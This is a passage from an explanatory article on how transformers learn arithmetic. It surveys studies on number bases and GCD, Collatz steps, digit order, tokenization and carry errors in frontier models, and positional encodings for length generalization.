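3. For any other pair, the answer is the largest number on the list of correct answers that divides the true one.

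In base 2, 160 is 10100000 and 120 is 1111000. The first ends in five zeros and the second in three, so 2³ = 8 is the largest power of 2 that divides both. The base-2 network outputs 8, but the greatest common divisor is 40. In base 10, the final digits of 160 and 120 show that 8 and 5 divide both numbers, and the base-10 network correctly outputs 40.

The greatest common divisor of 150 and 120 is 30. The base-10 network has no test for divisibility by 3. The largest number on its list that divides 30 is 10, so it outputs 10 for almost every pair with this greatest common divisor. In base 30, 150 and 120 are written with two digits each, as 5 0 and 4 0, and the base-30 network outputs 30.

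The rules also predict the accuracy on random pairs. Two random numbers have k as their greatest common divisor with probability 6/(π²k²). Adding this up over every k built from the primes of the base gives the last column of the table. For base 10, the sum is 6/π² × 4/3 × 25/24, or 84.4 per cent, against a measured 84.7. (An appendix to the study predicts 88.6 per cent, but its formula for combining several primes is wrong. With the correct sum, the rules fit better than the study itself suggests.)

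Charton did not look inside the networks, so counting zeros is only the most obvious explanation of the base-2 answers. But the order of learning supports the idea that the networks rely on final digits. The base-30 network first learned 2, 4, 3, 9, 5 and their products. It learned 25, which takes two digits to check, around epoch 50 (each epoch is 300,000 examples), and 8 and 27, which take three digits, around epochs 220 and 660.

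### Primes that the base does not show

A base-1000 network can learn to recognize multiples of 3, which it would never do if the base alone determined what it learned. One such network reached 13 correct divisors after 84 epochs, then made no visible progress for about a hundred more. It got 0.2 per cent of the pairs with divisor 3 right at epoch 188 and 93 per cent at epoch 193. By epoch 220 it had combined 3 with the divisors it had already learned, bringing the number of correct divisors to 22.

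Charton compares this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data, though here the data never repeated and there was nothing to overfit. These late discoveries came mostly in large bases, possibly because a test that needs every digit then involves fewer tokens. A number below a million, for example, has at most two digits in base 1000.

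Charton describes the result as a sieve. The network sorts pairs into groups by the divisors it can detect, and each new prime splits every existing group into multiples and non-multiples. This is quite different from Euclid's algorithm, the textbook method, which takes repeated remainders.

The training examples mattered more than the base. When the numbers are uniform up to a million, 90 per cent are above 100,000, so a network almost never trains on an easy pair such as 6 and 9. Charton switched to log-uniform sampling, which produces as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, and in a further experiment also made large divisors more common. The tests stayed the same, and the table gives the number of correct divisors in the best run of each kind.

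| Base | Uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers | Log-uniform numbers and divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 48 | 65 |
| 11 | 2 | 43 | 57 |
| 30 | 27 | 56 | 72 |
| 420 | 38 | 59 | 88 |
| 997 | 1 | 64 | 83 |

With log-uniform numbers, base 11 does better than base 420 did with uniform ones. The base still matters, but a large base, which keeps numbers short, now seems to help more than one with many small factors. Base 997 is prime and makes no small divisor visible, and it was among the worst bases with uniform numbers, but with log-uniform numbers it beats both 30 and 420.

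*Emergent properties with repeated examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) kept base 1000 and uniformly sampled numbers, and changed only how often examples recurred. After about a billion training examples, networks that saw each example once got 27 divisors right on average, while networks that cycled through the same 25 million examples about 42 times got 62 right.

Making all the divisors equally common in the training data makes the network's answers unstable. In base 10, one network's accuracy on random pairs was 81 per cent at one epoch and 6 per cent at the next. It still grouped the pairs as before, but its answer for each group kept changing. For the group whose divisors contain neither 2 nor 5, it answered 1 at epoch 266 and 73 at epoch 268. When small divisors are more common, the smallest member of a group is also the most frequent, so the network settles on it. The base therefore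 explains which pairs a network initially treats alike, but the third rule also depends on the training data.

### Numbers written as remainders

An encoding can also show divisibility by primes without showing divisibility by their squares. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, wrote each number as its remainders on division by the first hundred primes. Transformers then had to decide whether the number was squarefree, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. About 60.8 per cent of numbers are squarefree, so always answering "squarefree" gives that accuracy. Checking only for divisibility by small squares such as 4, 9 and 25 can raise it to roughly 97 per cent, but the remainders don't show this divisibility directly. A remainder of 0 for the prime 2, for example, shows that the number is even but not whether 4 divides it.

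The best network predicted whether a number is squarefree with 70.64 per cent accuracy. A network that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 reached 70.1 per cent, so the other 98 primes added only about half a percentage point. The remainder for 2 is enough to get this close because about 81 per cent of odd numbers are squarefree and only 41 per cent of even ones are. Guessing "squarefree" for every odd number and "not squarefree" for every even one is right 70.3 per cent of the time.

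The hundred remainders uniquely identify every number in the experiment, so in principle the network had all the information it needed, but it relied on what a single remainder shows. Networks given the task of finding the remainder on division by 4 did not do well either.

Some properties seem hard to learn in every encoding of this sort. The Möbius function is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. Lowry-Duda's networks predicted the sign no better than chance. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) proves that a simpler network, trained by a noisy form of gradient descent with realistic limits, almost certainly fails to learn the function from long inputs. The proof covers prime remainders and digits in a prime base. It doesn't cover transformers with learned token vectors, although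 Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

### The long Collatz step

The Collatz sequence halves a number n if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a longer jump along this sequence. The long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 173, the odd rule gives 260, and two halvings give 130 and then 65. If the first loop runs k times and the second k′ times, the result is

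κ(n) = ((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

For 173, k is 1 and k′ is 2.

Charton and Narayanan trained one network for each base from 2 to 57 on about 300 million random odd numbers below a trillion. Bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7 per cent accuracy, while base 11 reached only 37 per cent and base 3 only 25 per cent. Every even base except 38 reached at least 88 per cent, and most odd bases stayed below 72 per cent.

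Some bases worked better than others, as with the greatest common divisor, but here the networks mostly succeeded and failed on the same inputs. Those in bases 15 and 17 had similar accuracy, and out of 100,000 test numbers they were both right on 80,997 and both wrong on 16,955.

The inputs the two networks got right share certain endings in binary, even though neither network received numbers in binary. This happens because the end of a number's binary form determines how many times each loop runs. k is the number of consecutive 1s at the end. For example, 173 is 10101101 in binary, which ends in a single 1, so k is 1.

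A number with k = 1 has the form 4m + 1. The odd rule turns it into 6m + 2, and the first halving in the second loop gives 3m + 1. If m is even, the original number ends in 001 in binary, and the loop stops with k′ = 1 because 3m + 1 is odd. If m is odd, at least one more halving follows, and exactly one more if the original number ends in 1101, as 173 does. Charton and Narayanan prove that in general the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both loop lengths. Each pair of lengths therefore occurs for a fraction 1/2^(k+k′) of the odd numbers.

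During training, the networks learned to distinguish these endings one binary digit at a time. At first, a network in an odd base treats every input as if both loops ran once, which is correct for a quarter of them. It then separates numbers ending in 01 from those ending in 11 and uses k = 2 for the second group, which raises accuracy to 37.5 per cent. Each further digit splits the groups again. The final accuracies of the odd bases fall almost exactly on the levels that this process predicts:

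| Final binary digits the network distinguishes | Predicted accuracy (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | base 3: 24.8 |
| 2 | 37.5 | base 11: 37.3 |
| 3 | 56.3 | base 5: 55.4 |
| 4 | 71.9 | base 27: 71.4 |
| 5 | 82.8 | base 9: 82.6 |

The network learns the binary endings in the same order in every base because the function determines that order. Short endings cover more inputs than long ones, and each longer ending subdivides a group that the network already recognizes. The network learns more endings in even bases because the last digits reveal the binary ending. The last digit in base 24 fixes the last three binary digits, since 8 divides 24, and the last digit in base 32 fixes the last five. In an odd base, every binary digit depends on all the digits of the number.

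Charton and Narayanan also tested whether the order depends on how common each class is, by training on numbers with all values of k from 1 to 16 equally likely. Networks in odd bases fell to around zero accuracy, while most of those in even bases still scored above 80 per cent. More balanced data had greatly helped with common divisors, but networks in odd bases apparently need the large, easy classes to start learning this task.

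No one knows how a network working in an odd base finds a number's last binary digits. One idea was that it first converts the number to binary. Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks to convert between bases, and only 8 reached 98 per cent accuracy, all in cases where one base is a multiple of the other. They take this to refute the idea. The result is evidence against a full conversion, but the long Collatz step needs only the last few binary digits, and a network might work those out without being able to write all forty digits.

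Networks trained to output only the loop lengths, k and k′, did worse in most bases than those trained to output the full step. In base 30, accuracy was 56 per cent on the loop lengths and 89 per cent on the full step. In odd bases, the networks never got beyond always answering k = k′ = 1. Charton and Narayanan suspect that networks get stuck on this answer because it gets at least one of the two numbers right 75 per cent of the time, so training does little to move them away from it.

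### Correct arithmetic with the wrong loop length

The errors show that the networks had learned the formula for κ(n) but were applying it with the wrong k or k′. When the second loop should run more times than a network has learned, the network uses the largest k′ it has learned for that k. The base-11 network has learned only k′ = 1, so by this pattern it should turn 173 into 130, twice the correct answer. In most odd bases, around 70 per cent of all errors are the correct answer multiplied by a power of two.

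When k is too large, the networks usually use the largest k they have learned and set k′ to 1. This accounts for 80 to 95 per cent of such errors, depending on the base.

The base does affect the details of a network's wrong answers. The correct answer is always odd, and in an even base a network can guarantee an odd answer by choosing an odd last digit. A network that stops halving too early should output an even number, but in an even base it usually outputs a nearby odd number instead. In base 26, the two numbers usually differ by 1, 13 (half the base) or 169 (13 squared).

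Even the best networks have not learned loops that can run any number of times. In 100,000 tests, the base-24 network failed on every input with k of 11 or more. Its overall accuracy is still 99.7 per cent because such inputs are rare.

### Different procedures or different progress

When networks learn to compute common divisors from uniformly distributed training numbers, the base determines which procedure they learn. Networks using bases 10 and 11 give different answers because they test for divisibility by different primes. For the long Collatz step, all the networks learn in the same order, and the base mainly determines how far and how fast they progress.

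The difference likely arises because the greatest common divisor combines independent tests. A network can learn to detect 5 without detecting 3, so it first learns the tests that its base makes easy. In the Collatz step, the loop lengths depend only on powers of 2, and each binary digit builds on the previous ones, so the order of learning is largely fixed.

The contrast is only partial. With log-uniform numbers, networks in every base go on to learn small primes roughly in order, so their paths become more alike. In the Collatz task, the networks share a path in that they learn the same groups and make the same kinds of error, but their internal computations may well differ. A base-32 network can read five binary digits from one token, while a base-27 network has to combine information from the whole number.

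A base can also make a task easier to learn for reasons unrelated to divisibility tests. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) trained transformers on a single Collatz step, n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones, with numbers up to 200,000. Given enough data, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy in all six bases. But to reach 90 per cent within 30,000 training steps, they needed about 400 different training numbers in base 6, about 6,200 in base 8 and about 7,300 in base 2.

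The cause appears to be how far carries travel. Take 3 × 173 + 1 = 520. In base 6, 173 is 4 4 5. The last digit gives 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, so the network should write 4 and carry 2. The next digit, 4, gives 12 plus an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2, so the outgoing carry is 2 in every case. In any base divisible by 3, a digit's outgoing carry doesn't depend on the incoming one, so each output digit depends on only two input digits. In base 8, 173 is 2 5 5. A 5 passes on a carry of 1 if the incoming carry is 0 and 2 otherwise, so changing the last digit can affect digits much further to the left.

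Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need the least data, then checked whether 3 was special by replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1. The easy bases became 10 and 20, as the carries imply, while base 6 now needed about 10,000 numbers. How well a base works therefore depends on the task. Carries don't fully explain the differences between bases, since base 24 needed five times as many numbers as base 6 although both confine carries equally well. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that among bases that confine carries equally well, those with fewer digit symbols did better.

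A base can also make the results of a linear probe misleading, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez found with a separate base-8 network that trained for much longer. In base 8, a number's last two digits determine its remainder on division by 16, and a probe recovered that remainder perfectly from the trained network, from an untrained one and from the raw digits. Accuracy did differ for the first digit of the result, which depends on several input digits: it was 99.5 per cent from the trained network, 85 per cent from the untrained one and 61 per cent from the raw digits.

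## Digit order and where a number is cut

How far a carry can travel depends on the base, but the order in which a network writes the digits affects whether it has computed the carry by the time it needs it. People write the highest digit first but add from the lowest, so a transformer that writes sums in the usual order has to start with the digit people work out last. Multi-digit tokens add another difficulty because the tokenizer may split the answer at different places from the numbers being added.

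### A carry that runs through every column

Take 4567 + 5433 = 10000. The units add up to 10, so they produce a carry. The tens, hundreds and thousands each add up to 9, so each produces a carry only if it receives one. If we lower the last digit of either number by one, the units also add up to 9 and there are no carries.

| Order of the answer | 4567 + 5433 | 4567 + 5432 | What the first output digit depends on |
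|---|---|---|---|
| Highest digit first | 1 0 0 0 0 | 9 9 9 9 | All eight input digits |
| Lowest digit first | 0 0 0 0 1 | 9 9 9 9 | The two units digits |

In a four-column addition with 7 + 3 in the ones column, a network that writes the highest digit first must trace the carry through all four columns before it writes anything. Writing the lowest digit first lets it start from 7 + 3 and pass the carry along.

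Long carry chains are rare in random sums. Two random digits add up to 9 with a probability of 1 in 10, so the three columns below a given digit all add up to 9 in only one of every thousand sums. A network that checks just those three columns can almost always tell whether a carry is coming. High accuracy on random sums is therefore weak evidence that a network can follow long carry chains.

### Training on reversed answers

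In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) stated in two lemmas that producing the first digit of a sum requires every input digit only when the answer is written in the ordinary order, with the most significant digit first. They then trained a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits, using one token per digit and reversing only the answer. With 10,000 examples, the network reached 87.18 per cent accuracy in the ordinary order and 99.97 per cent in the reversed order. Accuracy on reversed answers jumped at around 2,500 examples. In further runs with five, seven and ten digits, the ordinary order needed more examples as the number of digits grew, while the reversed order needed about the same number each time.

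The reversed examples also had a dollar sign at each end, which the ordinary ones lacked. Lee and colleagues had found earlier that padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length improved accuracy in both orders, and that a single marker symbol could replace the padding. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the dollar signs.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the two networks had learned different procedures. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of the answer with random wrong ones and let each network write the third. In the reversed order, the third digit is the hundreds digit. The network got it exactly right 81 per cent of the time and was never off by more than 1, so it evidently added the two hundreds digits correctly whatever came before and went wrong only on the carry. In the ordinary order, the third digit is the units digit, which depends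 only on the units digits of the two numbers. The network got it right only 50 per cent of the time, so it relied on earlier answer digits that the calculation doesn't require.

Reversal doesn't always help. In *Shattered Compositionality*, the same architecture learned to add four numbers below 1,000 from a million examples, and it learned faster in the ordinary order. The proposed reason is that the network learns the simplest correlations first. A single input digit gives no information about any output digit, except that each number's hundreds digit helps to predict the thousands digit of the sum. The network therefore learns the rough size of the sum first, and it can learn the lower digits once it has partly learned the carries above them. When the training ignored errors in the thousands digit, the network never learned the other three digits.

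This explanation can't fully account for the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, because the same correlations hold for two numbers. The number of possible units-digit combinations may matter more. Two numbers have 100, which a network can learn as a table, but four numbers have 10,000.

Reversing the digits of answers also tends to hurt models that have already learned ordinary numbers. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3 learned addition less well from reversed answers than from ordinary ones. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, asked Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write its answers from right to left. Accuracy fell from 85.9 to 56.9 per cent in the final version, and from 81.6 to 22.7 per cent in a version from earlier in training. The ordinary and reversed tests used different sums, but chance differences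 between the samples are unlikely to explain drops this large. Reversed order seems to help only networks that learn arithmetic in that order from the beginning.

### Calculating from the right in ordinary notation

Reversing the digits of an answer changes both how it is written and the order in which the network calculates it. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, separated the two by using masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. Such a model can write 10000 in the usual digit order but fill in the last zero first.

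Kim and No trained a two-layer diffusion model with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. When the model filled in digits from the lowest to the highest, it got every test sum right, even when 28 or more columns in a row added up to 9. When it filled in whichever position it was most confident about, as diffusion models normally do, it got 99.2 per cent of the sums with these long runs right. A second model, whose training imitated the confidence-based order, got 90.8 per cent right in that order and still made no errors when it worked from the lowest digit up.

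The errors came at the column just above a long chain. In one example, the column had the digits 5 and 1 and an incoming carry, and the network wrote 6 instead of 7. It had used the column's outgoing carry, 0, rather than the incoming carry, 1. In 751 cases, the second network wrote this digit before any digit of the chain, and it followed the same rule in all of them. The digit was right 441 times and wrong 310 times.

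LLaDA-8B, a large pretrained diffusion model, behaved similarly. On 200 sums with a chain of 28 columns, it failed on 8.5 per cent when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, and on none when it started from the lowest digit. Each comparison used the same weights and notation, so the difference comes only from the order of calculation.

### How a network can write the highest digit first

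Ordinary transformers can learn to resolve a long chain of carries before they write any digits. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, analysed 44 small transformers that learned addition, subtraction or both, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits with one token per digit. The addition networks wrote the highest digit first, and most got more than 99.999 per cent of sums right.

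Their procedure begins by sorting the columns into three classes. A column that adds up to 10 or more certainly produces a carry, one that adds up to 8 or less certainly doesn't, and one that adds up to 9 depends on the column to its right. The network then settles the uncertain columns:

carry out of column i = yes, if column i adds up to 10 or more, or if it adds up to 9 and column i − 1 sends a carry; otherwise no

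In 4567 + 5433, the units add up to 10 and produce a carry. Each of the other columns adds up to 9, so the carry passes through all of them and the first digit of the answer is 1. In 4567 + 5432, the units also add up to 9, so no column produces a carry. This calculation also gives the network the carries for the later digits. To write each later digit, it adds the column's two digits and the carry, and keeps the last digit of the sum.

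Quirke and colleagues checked this account by ablating each attention head and each MLP at each token position and recording which answer digits changed. One five-digit network used 36 of these components. An automated search of fifteen two-layer addition networks found the parts of the same procedure in all of them.

A two-layer network can't apply the carry rule a dozen times in sequence in a single forward pass, so it must combine several columns at once. For example, it could find the nearest column to the right whose digits don't add up to 9, because that column alone determines the carry.

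An earlier single-layer network had reached only about 99 per cent accuracy. It could follow a carry through two columns but not three or more, so it failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222. The newer networks had a second layer, which gave them the capacity to resolve longer chains of carries. They also trained on an unlimited supply of sums with extra examples of rare cases, so training strongly favoured learning to handle these chains.

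### Looking one digit ahead

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to use a simpler method. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that a model checks only the next column to the right and guesses if that column doesn't settle whether there is a carry. For 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so the first digit must be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the model has to guess between 3 and 4. The correct answer is 402, because the units produce a carry.

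Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which use digit-wise tokens, with five sets of a hundred sums. Both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens added up to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. They did well on the other three sets, which included sums where the tens produced a carry directly. Linear probe results were consistent with this, since the activations behind the first digit contained little information about the third.

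Baeumel and colleagues' numerical prediction treats all sums of two digits as equally common, which they are not. There are 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and only 9 is uncertain, so they predict that the first digit will be right (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4 per cent of the time. That is close to Gemma's 97.1 per cent without a worked example in the prompt and Mistral's 97.5 per cent with one. But with random digits, 9 comes up 10 per cent of the time, so the rule should give about 95 per cent, which fits the results less well. The models do have trouble with the predicted cases, but Gemma reached 98.0 per cent with a worked example, so it must get many of them right instead of simply guessing.

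Adding more numbers makes more columns uncertain. With four numbers, each column can carry up to 3, so a column is uncertain whenever its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues again count the possible sums equally and predict 87.8 per cent accuracy on the first digit, while random digits would give 85 per cent. Both models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted as the sums grew to eleven numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for this trend. With more possible carries, a model has to fit more distinct states into the same range of activations, so a small error is more likely to change one digit into the next.

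Larger tokens don't remove the limit. Llama 3 8B splits 111382 + 111634 = 223016 into three-digit tokens, so it has to write 223 before 016. The hundreds digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only because they receive one from the tens. On sums like this, the model's accuracy dropped sharply on the last digit of the answer's first token, but it did well when the hundreds digits produced a carry on their own. It apparently uses only the first digit of each number's next token to predict the carry.

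Baeumel and colleagues studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and did not test whether larger ones look further ahead. Dalton's results for Olmo 3 also show how much accuracy depends on the choice of test sums. The model did best on sums where a carry ran through every column, scoring at least 96.8 per cent at all three stages of training. It did worst, at 66 to 74 per cent, on sums whose digits suggested a long chain of carries but didn't produce one. Extreme cases such as 9999 + 1 may be easier because they are familiar, and that sum does appear in the model's public training data.

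Dalton also looked in Olmo 3 for a carry mechanism like the one in the small networks. Linear probes could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then copied activations between sums with opposite carries, just before the model worked out the relevant column in its written steps. None of the 64 test pairs gave the predicted answer. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap succeeded in at most 12.5 per cent of cases. Olmo 3 may spread the carry over many components, or the interventions may have missed the right place.

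### Chunks from the left and from the right

A tokenizer with tokens for up to three digits can cut a long number from the left or from the right. Cutting from the right gives the same groups as commas do. Singh and Strouse illustrate the difference with a sum of two seven-digit numbers:

| Cut | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 208 0 | 352 945 6 | 118 315 36 |
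| From the right | 8 302 080 | 3 529 456 | 11 831 536 |

When the numbers are cut from the right, their last tokens add up to the last token of the answer (080 + 456 = 536), and the other tokens line up in the same way. When they are cut from the left, the answer's token boundaries don't line up with theirs, because the answer is one digit longer. The first tokens add up to 830 + 352 = 1182, which becomes 1183 with the carry from the next pair. Only the 118 fits in the first answer token. The 3 moves to the start of the second token, followed by 15, the middle digits of 208 + 945 = 1153.

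The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits numbers into groups of digits starting from the left. When Singh and Strouse used commas to force grouping from the right, with eight worked examples in each prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Other separators, such as spaces and number signs, had much the same effect.

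The fourth digit, which GPT-3.5 got wrong in nearly every failure on longer answers, is the digit that crosses a boundary, like the 3 in this example. Singh and Strouse's data suggest that misalignment between the answer and the input numbers matters more than misalignment between the two inputs. When the answer was as long as one of the inputs, GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in 900 sums, even though the inputs had different lengths in two thirds of those sums and so their tokens didn't line up. The model failed when the answer had different boundaries from both inputs.

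Most of GPT-3.5's remaining errors also came at token boundaries. In 75 of the 81, counted across both ways of cutting, the last digit of an answer token was off by one. That digit has to include the carry from the next token, which the model has not yet written.

GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When it repeated the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the prompt already had them. Using commas only in the answer helped less, so the model needed the input in aligned groups too. Scale reduced the difference between the two cuts but didn't remove it. The difference was small in GPT-4's June 2023 version and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model.

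Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested number formats on newer models. Some models did at least as well with ordinary commas as with plain digits, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Its tokenizer already separates every digit, so commas can't improve the grouping.

### Tokenizers compared from scratch

For *From Digits to Decisions*, Hugging Face trained the same type of model with each tokenizer. Each model had about 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on about 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Hugging Face then tested the models on basic arithmetic with five worked examples. The table shows the share of correct answers by number length.

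| Digits | Byte-pair encoding | Three digits, from the left | Three digits, from the right | Digit-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Cutting numbers from the right improved accuracy by two to four points at every length, except in multiplication. Digit-wise tokens improved it far more once numbers had three digits. A cut can't misalign them, and the model predicts less of the answer with each token. All the models were weak at longer arithmetic, so the table mainly shows which tokenizer makes it easier to start learning arithmetic. The differences were smaller on word problems.

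Hugging Face also took Llama 3 8B, which was trained with numbers split into three-digit groups from the left, and changed its tokenizer to split them from the right. Without any retraining, average accuracy on addition rose from 0.699 to 0.791. After a few examples, the model also wrote its answers in the new groups. In sums with a final carry, splitting from the left was slightly better when the numbers had a multiple of three digits, and splitting from the right was clearly better at other lengths. Switching the same model to single-digit tokens made it fail after a few digits, probably because the format was too different from what it had seen in training.

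### What goes wrong in frontier models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on frontier models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write only the answer. They used a hundred sums per length. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result.

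Most of the failures are of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the answer begins as if one number had been shifted a few places to the left or right. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right sums to exactly 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. Together, these account for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini mainly misaligned the numbers.

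The misalignments are clearly related to the tokens, since the most common shift in four models was one token. That was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which use three-digit tokens, and one place for Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens. GPT-5, which also uses three-digit tokens, was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that neither ended in a shorter token.

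This failure differs from the one Singh and Strouse found. The two numbers always had the same length, so their tokens lined up with each other. When that length is a multiple of three and there is a final carry, cutting from the left shifts every token boundary in the answer, yet GPT-5 did best at those lengths. The short token at the end seems to cause more trouble. Models with digit-wise tokens made more misalignment errors overall, and Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce such errors if they all have the same length. But the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show which tokenizer is better.

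Close carry errors show no comparable link to tokenization. Bie and colleagues selected sums with 15 close carries and compared the position of the first error with a simple model in which each close carry fails independently with probability p. Under this model, a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)^n, so even a small p makes very long sums unreliable. The predictions often matched the observed errors well, especially for Gemma 3, although several language models did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the units.

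These errors could come from limited lookahead or from imprecise column sums, and the definition of a close carry doesn't distinguish the two. If two digits add up to 9, a model that looks only one column ahead can't tell whether a carry will follow. A sum of 10 always produces a carry, and a sum of 8 never does. But all three cases can count as close, since 8 becomes 9 with an incoming carry. Limited lookahead would produce errors only when the digits themselves add up to 9, while imprecise sums would also produce them at 8 and 10. Counting the errors separately for digit sums of 8, 9 and 10 would show which explanation fits.

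## Marking positions so that a model can handle longer inputs

When frontier models misalign two long numbers, they pair the wrong digits, even if they could have added the right ones. Small networks have the same problem as soon as numbers get longer than those in training. Length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than any seen in training, is a common test of whether a network has learned a general procedure, since the school method of addition works for any number of columns. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, split addition into finding the digits of equal place value and adding them with the incoming carry. The same small addition table works at every length, but the digits' positions change with the length. Researchers have therefore tried several ways of marking which digits belong together.

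### Why eleven digits fail after training on ten

Suppose a network adds two n-digit numbers written lowest digit first, so that it can work out each carry before the next column needs it. The two digits it needs for each column are 2n + 1 and n tokens back, so the distances change with the length of the numbers. The network can get every training sum right by learning a separate pair of distances for each length, but this doesn't help it with a new length. To follow the general rule, it has to work out n and calculate the distances from it.

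Absolute positions, where each place in the sequence has its own learned vector, can lead a model to a similar shortcut. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, point out that when two three-digit numbers are added, the hundreds digits are always at positions 1 and 5, so the simplest solution is to memorize those positions. With four-digit numbers, position 4 holds a digit instead of the plus sign. They trained a network the size of GPT-2-small to add numbers of up to ten digits, with the work written out column by column. It got every ten-digit test sum right but every eleven-digit one wrong, because it left out digits and stopped after ten steps.

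Within the training range, fixed positions are useful. In the same study, padding all numbers with zeros to the same length and reversing the product let a small network multiply two twelve-digit numbers almost perfectly, while networks trained on the plain format failed at four digits. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) notes that addition follows the same rule in every column, a symmetry that absolute positions don't capture.

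Untrained position vectors do not fully explain why transformers fail on longer inputs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, packed many examples into each training sequence and shifted them so that training adjusted every position vector. Accuracy on addition still fell to chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than the training examples.

The errors also suggest that the networks have trouble finding the right digits to add. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained networks on ten-digit sums and tested them on eleven-digit sums. The networks often added the digits next to the correct ones. Placing the digits of each column side by side in the input only moved the mistake to neighbouring places in the output. Errors were about as common in sums with carries as in sums without them.

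### Random spaces

Shen and colleagues tried to break the shortcut by inserting spaces at random between the characters of each training example, so that a digit no longer had a fixed position or a fixed distance from its partner. This makes position and distance unreliable cues but adds no new ones, so the network has to rely on others, such as the order of the digits. A model trained on numbers of up to ten digits reached 99 per cent accuracy on eleven digits, 9 per cent on twelve and zero on thirteen.

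Results improved further when each written step repeated the digits still to be added. The next two digits to add are then always at the start of the two remaining strings, wherever the original numbers were. Accuracy was 96 per cent on twelve digits and 55 per cent on thirteen, but only when training started from a pretrained model. Replacing the position vectors with a fresh random tag on every token worked about as well. These tags let attention distinguish one 7 from another without encoding the position of either.

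Random spaces helped the network more when it had to apply arithmetic in a new setting. Shen and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of plain sums and short dialogues about sums that contained few long numbers. With absolute positions, accuracy on five-digit sums in dialogue was 12 per cent when the plain sums had regular spacing and 82 per cent when they had random spacing.

### Labels in the text

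Zhou, Bradley and colleagues put a label before each digit, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. If the answer is written lowest digit first, it becomes b1a8. After writing b, the network can use an induction circuit to find the 2 and the 9 that follow b in the two numbers. Attention matches on the label, however far away it is.

The network must also output the labels, so it has to learn their order. Training uses a random run of consecutive labels from a fixed list, so even short sums train the network on labels from the end of the list.

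Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained 20 networks for each maximum training length and tested them on 50-digit sums with a carry through every column. With the answer reversed, most networks trained on more than 40 digits got all the test sums right. With the highest digit first, none generalized to these sums until the researchers made long carry chains much more common in the training data.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined labels and reversed numbers with two changes to the positional encoding. The first, FIRE, adds a learned adjustment to each attention score. The adjustment depends on the distance between two tokens relative to the later token's position, which keeps the values for long sequences in much the same range as those for short ones. The second change numbers the tokens with random increasing integers from a wide range. Their best network trained on sums of up to 40 digits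 and got more than 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. Training on sums of up to 30 digits was enough only for 45-digit sums. Without labels, none of the positional encodings they tried generalized beyond the training lengths.
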